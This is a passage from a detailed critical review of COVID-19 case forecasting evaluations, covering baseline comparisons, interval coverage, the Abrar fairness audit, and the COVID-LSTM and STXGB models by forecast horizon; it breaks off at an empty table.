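Since relative WIS comes without a margin of error, Lopez and colleagues checked the state results with a regression. For each model, they estimated how the logarithm of its WIS depended on the forecast horizon, the phase of the epidemic in the state and the number of reported cases. They then compared each model's expected WIS at the same average number of cases. The Hub ensemble and six team models did better than the baseline, and eight team models did worse. The regression treats forecasts in the same state as related but assumes that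 different states are independent. Waves hit many states at once, so the states were not entirely independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the regression's estimate.

### How many models beat the baseline?

Lopez and colleagues write in their abstract that "most COVID-19 case forecasts outperformed a naïve baseline model", but in their discussion they write that few teams' forecasts did.

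The article's counts support the discussion over the abstract. For states, 7 of 22 models had a relative WIS below 1, which is less than a third. For the nation, 11 models did, out of 22 qualifying sets of forecasts. The baseline is presumably one of those 22, which would make it 11 of 21, or just over half. So "most" is true at best for national forecasts, which are about one in every 1,900 of the forecasts scored. The abstract might have meant individual forecasts instead of models, but the article doesn't count those, and the baseline beat many of the teams in most weeks.

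The text does not give the total number of models that beat the baseline for counties. At least two of the fourteen other models did, since LNQ-ens1 and the Hub ensemble beat it in every population group.

Probably only a few of the fourteen county models beat the baseline in counties, though the upper limit is hard to determine. Five of them beat it for both states and the nation: LNQ-ens1, the Hub ensemble, LANL-GrowthRate, Microsoft-DeepSTIA and CU-select. Even if all five also beat it in counties, a majority of eight would require three more models that had not beaten it at both larger scales. LANL-GrowthRate did not beat it in the smaller counties. Three models did improve as places got smaller, against the general trend, so a majority is possible but unlikely.

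This is a poor result for the field, given how little the baseline does. The other models may still have contained useful information. The Hub ensemble took its quantiles from the teams' submissions and beat the baseline at every scale, even though many of those submissions scored worse than the baseline on their own.

### Coverage

Most teams were overconfident. LNQ-ens1 was the only model whose 95% intervals contained the reported count at least 90% of the time at all scales. The lowest coverage for any model at any scale was 23%. If forecast errors followed a bell curve, that model would have needed intervals six to seven times as wide to reach 95%.

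No model, including LNQ-ens1, had 50% intervals that contained the outcome more than 36% of the time at any scale. For most models, including the Hub ensemble, the 80% intervals also contained the outcome well under 80% of the time.

LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained at most 36%. If its forecasts had been bell-shaped and too narrow by the same factor throughout, with 36% of outcomes inside the 50% intervals, its 95% intervals would have contained only about 83%. Its outer intervals were therefore relatively wider than its inner ones. A health official could have relied on the team's 95% range but would have been misled by its 50% range.

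Part of this may come from how WIS scores forecasts. It penalizes width only a tenth as much at the 95% interval as at the 50% interval, so widening the outer interval guards against misses and adds little penalty. That alone would not make the 50% intervals too narrow for a forecaster who reports their true beliefs, because WIS is a proper score. But a team with a wide outer interval can keep a good WIS even if its inner interval is poor.

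Lopez and colleagues name one other model, JHU_UNC_GAS-StatMechPool, that had better coverage than the Hub ensemble, both for states and for large counties. It isn't on the appendix's list of fifteen county models. It may have qualified only for the comparison of the largest counties, or LNQ-ens1, which is listed twice, may have been entered the second time in its place by mistake. In that case, there were sixteen county models including the baseline, and the article's count of fifteen leaves the baseline out.

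Unlike relative WIS, coverage has no adjustment for missing forecasts, and that matters most for LNQ-ens1.

### LNQ-ens1's missing weeks

LNQ-ens1 has forecasts for about two thirds of the evaluated period. The 45 to 49 weeks from 28 July 2020 to June 2021 make up 61% to 66% of the 74 weeks evaluated, so the team must have submitted nearly every week until it stopped. The gap in its record is a single block of about six months.

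LNQ-ens1's two-thirds completeness is about average for a county model. But the missing block covers the rise and fall of the Delta wave and the start of the Omicron wave. LNQ-ens1 therefore has no scores for the weeks in December 2021 when the Hub ensemble's last published forecasts got the worst WIS in its record and the reported counts in most places fell outside its 95% intervals at every horizon.

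An invented example shows how much the missed weeks could matter for coverage. Suppose LNQ-ens1's 95% intervals contained 92% of outcomes in the weeks it forecast and would have contained 60% in the weeks it missed. Its coverage for the full period would have been about 81%. It might still have been the best of the fifteen models, but it would not have looked well calibrated.

The effect on relative WIS could go in either direction. LNQ-ens1's direct comparison with the baseline uses only weeks up to June 2021, while the Hub ensemble's also uses the Delta and Omicron weeks, whose high counts weigh heavily. If the Hub ensemble did worse against the baseline in those later waves than it had before, LNQ-ens1's lead in the final figures is larger than its lead in the weeks that both forecast, and if the Hub ensemble did better, it is smaller. A comparison limited to the shared weeks would show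 which is the case, and the data are public.

There are still good reasons to take the lead seriously. The Hub's time stamps confirm that the LNQ-ens1 team made its forecasts in real time, without hindsight. The team also submitted forecasts in December 2020 and January 2021, when the winter wave was at its worst and all models had high WIS. It stopped in June 2021, when WIS was low for every model. A team trying to protect its average would have had more reason to skip the winter and continue through the quiet summer weeks.

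The regression on state forecasts gives a similar result. LNQ-ens1 had a better WIS than the baseline in all four phases of the epidemic (rising, peak, falling and low), and its 95% coverage was close to the target in each. The Hub ensemble also beat the baseline in all four phases, but its coverage was not as good. However, LNQ-ens1's rising phases all came before the Delta wave. The regression can adjust for weekly case numbers, but it can't show how the model would have performed against a variant that spread faster than any in its training data.

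The forecasts also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If LNQ-ens1 covered every county, it made about 600,000 county forecasts, but these include only one large national surge. A model could have done well in that surge because its method was good or because one of its assumptions happened to suit that winter, and scores from one winter aren't enough to tell which.

The scores also don't show why LNQ-ens1 did well. The team described it as a combination of three machine-learning models, which it weighted by hand each week according to their performance the week before. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the advantage came from one of the component models, a particular dataset, the hand weighting or something else. Combining models can't be the whole explanation, since other ensembles in the evaluation did worse. The team's description isn't enough for others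 to reliably reproduce the result, and the weights may have depended on the judgement of whoever chose them.

A county official who needed a forecast in September 2021 could not have used LNQ-ens1. The Hub ensemble was the best model available through the whole period. Its lead over the baseline includes Delta and the first weeks of Omicron, so in that limited sense it has the stronger claim to be called reliable, though LNQ-ens1 has the stronger claim for the first eleven months.

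### Would a weighted ensemble have done better?

If some models are consistently better than others, an ensemble should improve by giving them more weight. From 1 February 2021, the Hub tested this with COVIDhub-trained_ensemble, which took a weighted median of the models with the best recent scores. Details of the procedure changed over time.

To find a weighted median, the Hub puts the forecasts in order and adds up their weights until it reaches half of the total. Suppose five models predict the following median numbers of cases for a county (the numbers are invented):

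| Forecast | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Running total | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The plain median is 60. The weighted median is 50, because the running total first passes one half there.

The trained ensemble did not outperform the plain median ensemble. This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the evaluation because the Hub built both ensembles from the same pool of submissions, for the same places and dates, so they differ mainly in how they combined the forecasts. It also covers 47 weeks, including Delta and the beginning of Omicron. The comparison between the trained ensemble and LNQ-ens1 is much weaker because the two overlapped for only about 20 weeks, between the end of the winter wave and the start of Delta.

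Lopez and colleagues think the weighting didn't help because there was little historical data to learn from and because teams started and stopped submitting forecasts. Both problems are worse for a new disease. By February 2021, the Hub had about six months of scored case forecasts, and a team whose model had a large weight might not submit a forecast the following week.

The changing epidemic may be another reason. In the example above, the model that predicted 40 might have received its weight of 0.40 during a decline, when low forecasts were usually right. If cases then started to rise, the weights would pull the ensemble down until the new errors outweighed the old ones. The plain median avoids this problem because it doesn't weight models by their past errors.

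From the week of 15 November 2021, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used the weighted method for its official death forecasts, but it kept the plain median for its official case forecasts to the end.

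## Were forecasts equally good for every kind of county?

Forecasts were generally worse in small counties than in large ones, after adjusting for the fewer cases that small counties report. The table lists the five population groups that Lopez and colleagues scored separately. Its last column shows how many cases a county in each group would report in a week with 200 new cases per 100,000 people, roughly the national average for the period they studied.

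| Group | Population | Weekly cases at 200 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | up to 8,908 | up to 18 |
| Second | 8,909 to 18,662 | 18 to 37 |
| Third | 18,663 to 36,742 | 37 to 73 |
| Fourth | 36,743 to 93,230 | 73 to 186 |
| Largest | more than 93,230 | more than 186 |

### Why a low error in a small county is not skill

Grouping counties by size keeps the low errors of small counties from distorting the averages. If a county of 5,000 people usually reports two cases a week, a team that forecasts zero every week will usually be off by two. A team that forecasts 1,900 cases for a county of a million people that reports 2,000 is off by 100. By mean absolute error (MAE), the first team looks fifty times better, although it made no real attempt to forecast.

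Comparing each error with the baseline's error in the same county corrects this. If the baseline misses by one case in the small county and by 200 in the large one, the forecast of zero has twice the baseline's error and the forecast of 1,900 has half the baseline's error. Relative WIS makes the same comparison for a group of counties.

The effect also appears in real forecasts. In *The forecast of COVID-19 spread risk at the county level*, a test of one model, MAE rose with the number of cases a county had reported. The correlation between predicted and actual cases hardly changed, staying at about 0.8 for most counties except those with fewer than 2,000 total cases.

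### How skill changed with size

Eleven sets of forecasts covered the nation, states and counties well enough for Lopez and colleagues to compare them across all three. A narrow majority did worse relative to the baseline as places got smaller. Leaving out the Hub ensemble, three models improved in smaller places, one showed no clear pattern, and the other five or six did worse, depending on whether the eleven include the baseline.

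An official in a rural county who chose LANL-GrowthRate for its good record on state forecasts would have done better using the previous week's count as the forecast.

The general decline is a little surprising. As Lopez and colleagues note, forecasters of other infectious diseases have often had more success at small scales, probably because current conditions in a county predict that county's future better than they predict the state's.

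They suggest the decline is probably due to chance. Random variation averages out over thousands of infections in a large county, but a single nursing home outbreak can double a small county's weekly total. If people caught the virus independently, the count would typically fall within about 45 cases, or 2%, of an expected 2,000, but within two cases, or 50%, of an expected four. Infections actually occur in clusters, so the variation is larger than this.

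But chance can't be the whole explanation, because it also makes the baseline less accurate. Suppose a county's expected count is four cases every week and infections are independent. The table compares the baseline with two forecasters who both know the expected count. One also knows how much the count will vary around four, and the other submits four for all seven quantiles.

| Forecast | Average miss of the median | Average WIS | Relative to baseline |
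|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.2 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Four, with the right spread | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Four, with no spread | 1.6 | 1.56 | 1.30 |

The baseline has the worst median because it copies last week's random fluctuation into this week's forecast. It still beats the overconfident forecaster because its spread is based on past changes in the county's counts, which include such fluctuations. Random fluctuations therefore improve a good model's score relative to the baseline if the model allows for them, and worsen it otherwise. Most of the Hub's models were overconfident, which may be why some did worse than the baseline in small counties, but Lopez and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

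They do suggest that models for small places should account for chance explicitly. *Data-driven prediction of COVID-19 cases in Germany for decision making* describes the same difficulty. The modellers judged that a German county could have too few infections for a model with no randomness, so they fitted their model to each federal state and scaled it down. For each county, they estimated only its share of the state's infections and the amount of noise in its counts.

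Lopez and colleagues also suggest making more use of information from neighbouring counties and nearby cities. Their evidence comes from state forecasts, where the Hub ensemble's relative WIS tended to be similar in neighbouring states. Moran's I, which measures this clustering and is near 0 for a random pattern and near 1 for strong clustering, was 0.36. This suggests the models missed something that neighbouring states share.

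Small counties may also be hard to forecast because they have short case histories and differ so much from one another, as *A machine learning and clustering-based approach for county-level COVID-19 analysis* argues. *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts* found a similar problem with hospitalization forecasts, whose errors relative to hospital capacity were larger and more variable in less populous counties.

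### The audit of errors across counties

In a 2025 audit, Abrar and colleagues examined whether forecast errors were larger in some communities than in others. They used forecasts from 36 models, covering 3,067 counties. The models were not all independent efforts, since five came from Columbia University and five, including the baseline, came from the Hub itself.

They scored each forecast by its mean pinball loss over the seven quantiles, which is half its WIS, and divided this by the county's population. They then used regressions to estimate how the error changes with one characteristic of a county while holding others fixed. The regressions adjusted for the share of residents aged 65 and over, several health conditions, the state, the horizon, the phase of the epidemic, the type of model and whether it used data on people's movements.

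Three features of this design affect how to read the results:

- The audit measures error per resident, with no comparison to the baseline in the same county. It therefore doesn't measure skill in the sense that relative WIS does.
- The regressions don't adjust for the number of cases. If two counties of equal size report 250 and 500 cases, and both forecasts are 20% too low, the county with more cases has twice the error per resident.
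- Abrar and colleagues dropped the largest 1% of errors and took the square root of the rest, because a few enormous errors would otherwise have dominated. Their percentages describe the square root of the loss, so the difference in the loss itself is roughly twice as large when the percentage is small.

### Urban and rural counties

Abrar and colleagues found that errors were 2.7% higher in small and medium metropolitan areas than in large ones, and 6.5% higher in the least urban counties, a group that combines micropolitan counties (those around small towns) with rural ones. These errors are square roots of the loss, so the loss itself was about 5% and 13% higher, respectively.

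Chance would produce a gap like this even if every forecast were as good as possible. At 200 cases per 100,000 people, unavoidable random variation alone produces a pinball loss of about 10 per 100,000 residents in a county of 10,000, and about 1 in a county of a million. *Auditing the Fairness of COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the audit, put the average gap between the least urban counties and the large metropolitan ones at 7.3 per 100,000 after adjusting only for age. Chance could plausibly account for much of that gap, though errors from different sources don't simply add up.

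(Abrar and colleagues describe the gap as hundreds of cases for an area of a million people. Their own figure, 0.000073 per resident, gives 73.)

### Race and ethnicity

Abrar and colleagues measured race and ethnicity by the shares of a county's residents who are Hispanic, Black and Asian, with the White share as the reference. The second column below gives the regression's multiplier for each share. They interpret the Hispanic multiplier of 1.216 to mean that each 1% increase in a county's Hispanic population raises the error by about 21.6%.

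That can't be right. Effects multiply in this kind of regression, so if each percentage point raised the error by a factor of 1.216, a county that is half Hispanic would have errors more than 17,000 times (1.216 to the power of 50) those of a county with no Hispanic residents. But in the 2024 version, Abrar and colleagues found that the median error was only about 29% higher in counties with a Hispanic majority than in those with a White majority.

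The multiplier for the Asian share of a county's population is even stranger, at 4.87 in one phase of the epidemic. If it applied to each percentage point, a county that is 10% Asian would have errors 7.5 million times as large as a county with no Asian residents.

The results make sense if the regression used proportions (0 to 1) instead of percentages. The 21.6% is then the difference between a county with no Hispanic residents and one where every resident is Hispanic. The table gives the results under this assumption, with the square root undone in the last two columns.

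| Group | Published multiplier | Change in loss, share from 0 to 100% | Change in loss, share up 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 1.216 | +48% | +4% |
| Black | 0.976 | −5% | −0.5% |
| Asian | 0.515 | −73% | −12% |

On this reading, the loss would be about 29% higher for a county that is 70% Hispanic than for one that is 5% Hispanic, which matches the raw gap in the 2024 version. The exact match is partly due to chance, since the two analyses adjust for different things, but the size of the gap is about right.

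The figure for a wholly Asian county is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The median county is 0.7% Asian, and only a third of counties are more than 1% Asian. The Asian result may also largely reflect where people live, because Asian residents live mostly in large metropolitan areas, where errors per resident were lower for everyone. Abrar and colleagues ran separate regressions for urbanisation and for race and ethnicity, so neither adjusts for the other.

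The published margins of error are also too narrow. The 95% confidence interval for the Hispanic multiplier spans only 1.209 to 1.223 because the regression treats about 1.5 million observations as independent. But the data cover only 3,067 counties, so each appears about 500 times with the same Hispanic share, and neighbouring counties went through the same waves.

### Case rates as an explanation

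Abrar and colleagues suggest that the differences could come from poorer case or mobility data, more complicated patterns of spread, or worse access to testing and care, but they did not check any of these explanations. Poor testing does not easily explain the differences by itself, because a county that detects fewer cases will tend to have a smaller error per resident. Poor testing could raise the error only by making the counts more erratic.

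A simpler possible explanation is that some counties had more cases per resident at certain times. Two results suggest this. The Hispanic gap was widest, at 28.1%, for the baseline model type, which uses only a county's past case counts. The gaps also changed greatly from one phase to another, as the table shows. The figures are on the published square-root scale. Those for Hispanic and Black residents compare a population share of 100% with a share of zero, and the last column compares micropolitan and rural counties with large metropolitan ones.

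| Phase | Hispanic share | Black share | Micropolitan and rural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (from July 2020) | +101.8% | +113.0% | +11.6% |
| 1 | +36.6% | −6.7% | +11.3% |
| 2 | +10.8% | −16.3% | −4.2% |
| 3 | +15.6% | +15.2% | +12.4% |
| 4 | −8.2% | −42.5% | +2.1% |
| 5 | −0.3% | −20.1% | −8.5% |
| 6 | +12.0% | +12.7% | +12.0% |

The Black share of a county's population was associated with a 2.4% reduction in error overall but a doubling in the first phase. The summer wave of 2020 was worst in the South and Southwest, where many counties with large Black and Hispanic populations are. The regression gives each state one adjustment for the whole period, so it can't account for a wave that hit Arizona in July and Wisconsin in October, or for very different outbreaks within the same state.

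Forecasts could still have been worse in heavily Hispanic counties for reasons unrelated to case rates, and the gap did persist in most phases. Repeating the regression with relative WIS as the outcome, or adjusting for the number of cases, would test this. If the gap disappeared, the models would have been about equally skilful in both kinds of county, and higher case counts in heavily Hispanic counties would explain the original difference.

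### Counties are not groups of people

Even a perfect regression on counties couldn't show how large the errors were for Hispanic or Black people, because each Hub forecast covers everyone in the county. If a team forecast 200 cases and the county reported 300, the data don't show whether the 100 additional patients were Hispanic or White. Abrar and colleagues acknowledge that they used population shares because county case counts by race and ethnicity were not available for this purpose. But their summary still describes errors as 21.6% higher "for Hispanic populations", which their method can't show.

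Most Hispanic people live outside the counties with the highest Hispanic shares. The regression gives a rural Texas border county with a few thousand residents the same weight as Los Angeles County, which has millions of Hispanic residents.

The county results are still useful. A county health department acts for the whole county, so a poor forecast can affect everyone there. An official in a heavily Hispanic county has reason to ask whether forecasts for such counties tend to be worse.

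### Comparing individual models

Abrar and colleagues also built a public dashboard that, for each model, divides the average loss per resident in one kind of county by the average in another. In their example, most models had a ratio above 1, meaning a higher loss in counties where Hispanic residents are the largest group than in counties where White residents are. IowaStateLW-STEM had a median ratio of 1.59 across phases and horizons, with a range from 1.17 to 4.77. LUcompUncertLab-VAR_3streams had a median of 1.28 and a much narrower range, from 1.23 to 1.33. Abrar and colleagues suggest that the second model might be the better choice.

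The two models probably weren't compared over the same phases. The dashboard lists about 26 results per county for the Iowa State model and 17 for the other. Seven phases and four horizons make 28 combinations, so the second model seems to have missed about three phases. If one of them was the first phase, when the gap was widest, we could infer little about the model from its narrow range. A ratio near 1 also doesn't show that a model is accurate, since a model that is equally bad everywhere would have one.

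### What happens with a different model and period

Some of the same researchers later repeated the comparison on their own model, outside the Hub. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*, trained a deep learning model on case counts and mobility data from 2020 and tested it on 49 days of the same year. They labelled each county by its largest racial or ethnic group, which gave 2,825 White, 127 Black, 126 Hispanic and 6 Asian counties.

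The average loss per resident was slightly higher in Hispanic counties than in White ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The loss in Black counties was about a quarter of the White figure, and in Asian counties about a fifth. The data ended on 30 November 2020, when some of the worst outbreaks were in largely White counties in the upper Midwest. This result therefore also fits with errors being largest where the virus was spreading most.

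Awasthi and colleagues then added a penalty to the model's training for errors associated with a county's racial or ethnic make-up. The errors became more equal, but mainly because the forecasts for Black and Asian counties got worse. The average loss rose for every group, from 0.60 to 1.02 per 1,000 residents in Black counties, from 0.48 to 1.74 in Asian counties, and by more than a quarter in White and Hispanic counties.

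## Which models were most accurate at one, two, three and four weeks ahead?

The Hub ensemble made the most accurate one-week forecasts in both studies that scored county models separately at each horizon. At four weeks, machine-learning models that one research group tested retrospectively had smaller errors than the ensemble. One of the group's models was more accurate than the ensemble from two weeks ahead, and the others from three or four. All of these results come from one winter, 2020–21, and compare only single-number forecasts.

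### How quickly accuracy fell

Forecasts got worse at longer horizons. Lopez and colleagues found that calibration, WIS and coverage were all worse at four weeks than at one. Around the January 2021 turning point and again in December 2021, the reported national count fell inside the Hub ensemble's 95% interval only for the one-week forecasts.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub evaluations show one-week and four-week results for the largest counties as plots of coverage and average WIS over time. Their plots of relative WIS by horizon cover only the nation and the states, as does the Hub's online dashboard. A ranking of county models at each horizon therefore has to come from other studies.

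Errors grow with the horizon partly because small errors in the expected growth rate compound. Suppose a county reports 100 cases this week, and cases then grow by 20% a week to 120, 144, 173 and 207. A team that expected 10% growth a week would have forecast 110, 121, 133 and 146, missing by 10 cases in the first week and 61 in the fourth.

Irregular reporting, by contrast, affects forecasts equally at every horizon. If a health department falls behind and leaves 25 cases out of a week's count, every forecast for that week is off by 25, whether the team made it one week earlier or four. Such irregularities can outweigh anything a model gets right about growth at one week ahead, but growth matters much more at four weeks.

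Abrar and colleagues used a regression to estimate the average decline across the 36 county models in their audit. It gives a multiplier for each horizon relative to one week. The multipliers apply to the square root of the loss per resident, so the last column shows their squares, which approximate the change in the loss itself.

| Horizon | Multiplier on the square root of the loss | Approximate multiplier on the loss |
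|---|---|---|
| One week | 1 | 1 |
| Two weeks | 1.119 | 1.25 |
| Three weeks | 1.211 | 1.47 |
| Four weeks | 1.300 | 1.69 |

The true decline in average accuracy was probably steeper. Abrar and colleagues dropped the largest 1% of errors before fitting the regression, and many of those probably came from four-week forecasts made during surges. Taking square roots also shrinks large errors more than small ones.

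They also found that the gaps between communities narrowed at longer horizons. If the regression used proportions, the table gives the difference in the square root of the loss between a county where everyone belongs to the group and one where nobody does.

| Horizon | Hispanic share | Black share | Asian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | +29.8% | −6.3% | −77.2% |
| Two weeks | +24.6% | −3.1% | −62.3% |
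| Three weeks | +18.5% | −1.3% | −38.7% |
| Four weeks | +16.8% | 0.0% | −20.1% |

One possible reason is that chance and irregular reporting, which affect small counties more, account for a larger share of the error at one week than at longer horizons. Asian residents live mostly in large metropolitan counties, where forecasts would be more accurate at one week. That advantage would fade as forecasts for counties of every size start to miss the same waves. The gap for Hispanic residents also shrinks, but more than half of it remains at four weeks, so this explanation fits it less well.

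### COVID-LSTM

The most detailed comparison of county models by horizon is in *A spatiotemporal machine learning approach to forecasting COVID-19 incidence* (Lucas, Vahedi and Karimzadeh, 2021). They built COVID-LSTM at the University of Colorado Boulder and tested it on the 17 weeks from 31 October 2020 to 20 February 2021. Over this period, cases rose steeply in the autumn, peaked around the new year and then fell.

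An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time, updating a memory at each step. Three sets of learned weights, called gates, control what enters the memory, what the network discards and what it passes on. For COVID-LSTM, each step is a week, and the input is the current week plus the nine before it.

For every county and week, the network receives ten numbers:

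- two from case reports: the new cases that week and a running average of cumulative cases
- four from the movements of Facebook users: the share who stayed within a small area all day, the change in movement since February 2020, and how fast each of these was changing
- two from Facebook friendships, which measure how much COVID-19 there was in socially connected counties
- two from the weather: the average minimum and maximum temperature

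The friendship numbers are the least obvious. Facebook publishes an index of how likely a user in one county is to be friends with a user in another. Lucas and colleagues used it to weight the case rates of other counties:

proximity to cases in county i = sum over counties j of (case rate in j) × (connectedness of i and j) / (total connectedness of i)

Suppose three quarters of a county's connectedness is with a county reporting 40 cases per 10,000 people, and one quarter is with a county reporting 20. The first county's proximity to cases is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 20 = 35. The connected counties need not be neighbours. For example, a college town may have close ties to a city several hundred miles away, and an outbreak in the city would raise the town's proximity to cases before its own cases rose.

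Each network has two LSTM layers of 64 units, a layer of 32 ordinary units and a single output. Lucas and colleagues trained ten copies of the network from different random starting points and used the median of their forecasts, because a single training run can turn out unusually well or badly. They trained on all counties in the 48 contiguous states together, so a county with a short history could benefit from patterns elsewhere. They used only data from before each forecast date.

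They smoothed the case counts with a seven-day average for training but scored the forecasts against the raw counts. The table gives the MAE in cases per county for five of the models they compared.

| Model | One week | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 78.8 | 121.9 | 155.4 | 183.3 |
| COVID-LSTM | 87.3 | 111.0 | 121.5 | 133.2 |
| Hub baseline | 91.1 | 139.6 | 180.1 | 214.6 |
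| FAIR-NRAR (Facebook) | 98.3 | 157.0 | 192.1 | 213.1 |
| Google_Harvard-CPF | 136.1 | 200.9 | 259.9 | 321.3 |

The ensemble here is COVIDhub-ensemble, the Hub's official combined forecast, which in those months was also a plain median of the submitted models.

At one week, COVID-LSTM's error was 11% higher than the ensemble's, but it was 9% lower at two weeks, 22% lower at three and 27% lower at four. The ensemble's error was 13% to 15% lower than the baseline's at all four horizons. From one week to four, error grew by a factor of 2.3 for the ensemble, 2.4 for the baseline and 1.5 for COVID-LSTM.

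If weekly changes in a county's cases were independent of each other, the baseline's error would grow with the square root of the horizon, doubling between the one-week and four-week forecasts. The error grew faster because cases tended to keep rising or keep falling from one week to the next. A model can use this persistence, and COVID-LSTM apparently did so better than the ensemble.

To see where the errors came from, Lucas and colleagues added up the county forecasts to get national totals. At one week, both COVID-LSTM and the ensemble forecast too few cases while the epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. At four weeks, this bias was still very evident in the ensemble, whose forecasts were in effect too close to the baseline, but it was less pronounced in COVID-LSTM.

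### Why one-week forecasts were a different problem

Lucas and colleagues also scored COVID-LSTM against a seven-day rolling average of the counts, which lowered its MAE by 28% at one week (from 87.3 to 62.6), 15% at three weeks and 9% at four weeks.

So irregular reporting probably accounted for a much larger share of the one-week error than of the four-week error. Holidays made reporting more irregular. The country reported 240,000 new cases on 23 December 2020, fewer than 100,000 on Christmas Day, and 240,000 again on 31 December. COVID-LSTM's errors peaked around the holidays in late November and late December.

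Lucas and colleagues argue that evaluators should score forecasts against smoothed counts, because scoring against raw counts penalizes models for failing to predict clerical delays. This is a reasonable argument, especially for an official who wants to know whether transmission is rising. But they scored only their own model this way, and they had trained it to predict smoothed counts. The ensemble's error would probably have fallen too, so the smoothed results can't show that COVID-LSTM would have been the most accurate model at one week.

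Its small lead over the baseline at one week, about four cases per county, also depends on how much history the network is given. When Lucas and colleagues varied the length, the one-week MAE ranged from 86 to 97. Some versions did worse than the baseline, and none came close to the ensemble's 79. The published figure is more trustworthy because they chose the nine-week lag by cross-validation on a sample of the training data, without using the test weeks, and kept it even though ten weeks turned out slightly better.

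### Two rivals with a different set of counties

Lucas and colleagues also included CMU-TimeSeries, from Carnegie Mellon University, and UMass-MechBayes, from the University of Massachusetts. At one week, CMU-TimeSeries had an MAE of 811 cases per county and UMass-MechBayes had one of 458, so they look five to nine times worse than the baseline. At four weeks, their MAEs were 1,706 and 1,307.

The figures for CMU-TimeSeries and UMass-MechBayes are not comparable with the others, because Lucas and colleagues averaged each model's errors over the counties it had forecast. CMU-TimeSeries forecast only 199 counties and UMass-MechBayes between 485 and 490. Lucas and colleagues note this in footnotes but list the figures alongside the others in the table.

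As a rough calculation, the baseline's average error of 91 cases per county adds up to about 283,000 cases a week over about 3,100 counties. CMU-TimeSeries' average error of 811 cases over 199 counties adds up to 161,000, or 57% of the baseline's total. If those were the 199 most populous counties, they held more than half of the country's people, and the baseline may well have made more than half of its total error there too. The two models could then have been about equally accurate in those counties.

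The percentage errors support this. Lucas and colleagues calculated them only for the 50 most populous counties.

| Model | One week | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 19.7% | 32.3% | 43.0% | 43.3% |
| COVID-LSTM | 22.1% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| Hub baseline | 23.3% | 37.6% | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| CMU-TimeSeries | 24.3% | 38.0% | 49.4% | 47.3% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 24.9% | 38.2% | 53.9% | 62.7% |

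In this comparison, CMU-TimeSeries is about as accurate as the baseline at one and two weeks ahead and slightly more accurate at three and four. UMass-MechBayes is close to the baseline up to three weeks ahead and clearly worse at four.

The ensemble is again ahead at one week and COVID-LSTM from two weeks on, but COVID-LSTM's four-week error is now only 12% lower than the ensemble's, compared with 27% when measured by MAE over all counties. MAE depends heavily on the few counties with the most cases, whose counts could swing sharply. In Los Angeles County, for example, reported cases fell by about 40% in a single week in January 2021. Percentage error treats the 50 counties equally but favours forecasts that are too low. COVID-LSTM leads from two weeks on under both measures, so its lead probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure, though its size does.

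### STXGB

The second study, *Spatiotemporal prediction of COVID-19 cases using inter- and intra-county proxies* (Vahedi, Karimzadeh and Zoraghein, 2021), evaluates a model called STXGB on 14 weekly forecast dates from 25 October 2020 to 24 January 2021, so the two studies' test periods largely overlap. Two of its three authors also worked on COVID-LSTM.

STXGB uses gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones. Each tree splits the data by simple rules, such as whether a county's case rate rose last week. Vahedi and colleagues trained a separate model for each horizon, on up to 43 weeks of data for each of 3,103 counties.

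The model predicts the natural logarithm of new cases per 10,000 people, plus one. To get a number of cases, they reversed the steps:

cases = (e^prediction − 1) × population / 10,000

If the model's output for a county of 58,000 people is 3.0, the forecast is (e³ − 1) × 5.8, or about 111 cases. The model was trained on logarithms of case rates so that a few very large counties would not dominate the training. The forecasts were then scored in case counts, so large counties dominate the scores.

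All versions of STXGB use four weeks of past case rates and temperatures, along with ten fixed characteristics of each county, such as population density and household income. STXGB-FB adds the Facebook data on movement and friendship. STXGB-SG instead uses mobile phone location records from the company SafeGraph, and measures the connection between two counties by how many phones travelled from one to the other.

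Information about other counties improved the forecasts. One week ahead, the version without movement data or connections between counties had an MAE of 69.6 cases, compared with 64.3 for STXGB-FB and 64.9 for STXGB-SG.

The next table shows how much lower STXGB's MAE was than that of the Hub's two models, averaged over the 14 dates. A negative number means STXGB did worse.

| Comparison | One week | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |
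|---|---|---|---|---|
| STXGB-FB against the baseline | −3.6% | 6.5% | 13.3% | 19.3% |
| STXGB-SG against the baseline | −6.7% | 4.5% | 14.3% | 20.2% |
| STXGB-FB against the ensemble | −16.3% | −6.4% | −0.1% | 4.6% |
| STXGB-SG against the ensemble | −19.4% | −8.3% | 1.6% | 6.3% |

Both versions were less accurate than the baseline at one week ahead and more accurate at two, three and four weeks. Only STXGB-SG was more accurate than the ensemble at three weeks, by less than 2%, but both versions were more accurate than the ensemble at four.

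The leads over the ensemble are small for a test with 14 dates. At four weeks, STXGB-SG had the lower error on 8 of the 14, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about 40% of the time. At three weeks it had the lower error on 10 dates, which a coin would match or exceed about 9% of the time. These percentages overstate the evidence, because forecasts from consecutive weeks tend to succeed or fail together. At two weeks, STXGB-SG won on 8 dates but had a higher average error, so its losses must have been larger on average than its wins.

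The first and third rows of the table together imply that the ensemble's error was roughly 11% to 15% lower than the baseline's at every horizon, close to the 13% to 15% in the COVID-LSTM study. This steady lead is one of the best-supported results by horizon.

### Where STXGB gained and lost

Vahedi and colleagues report the comparison with the baseline for every forecast date. STXGB-FB did well when cases were moving steadily in one direction and badly around the peak. The table shows the model's average improvement over the baseline for two groups of dates.

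| Forecast dates | One week | Two weeks | Three weeks | Four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
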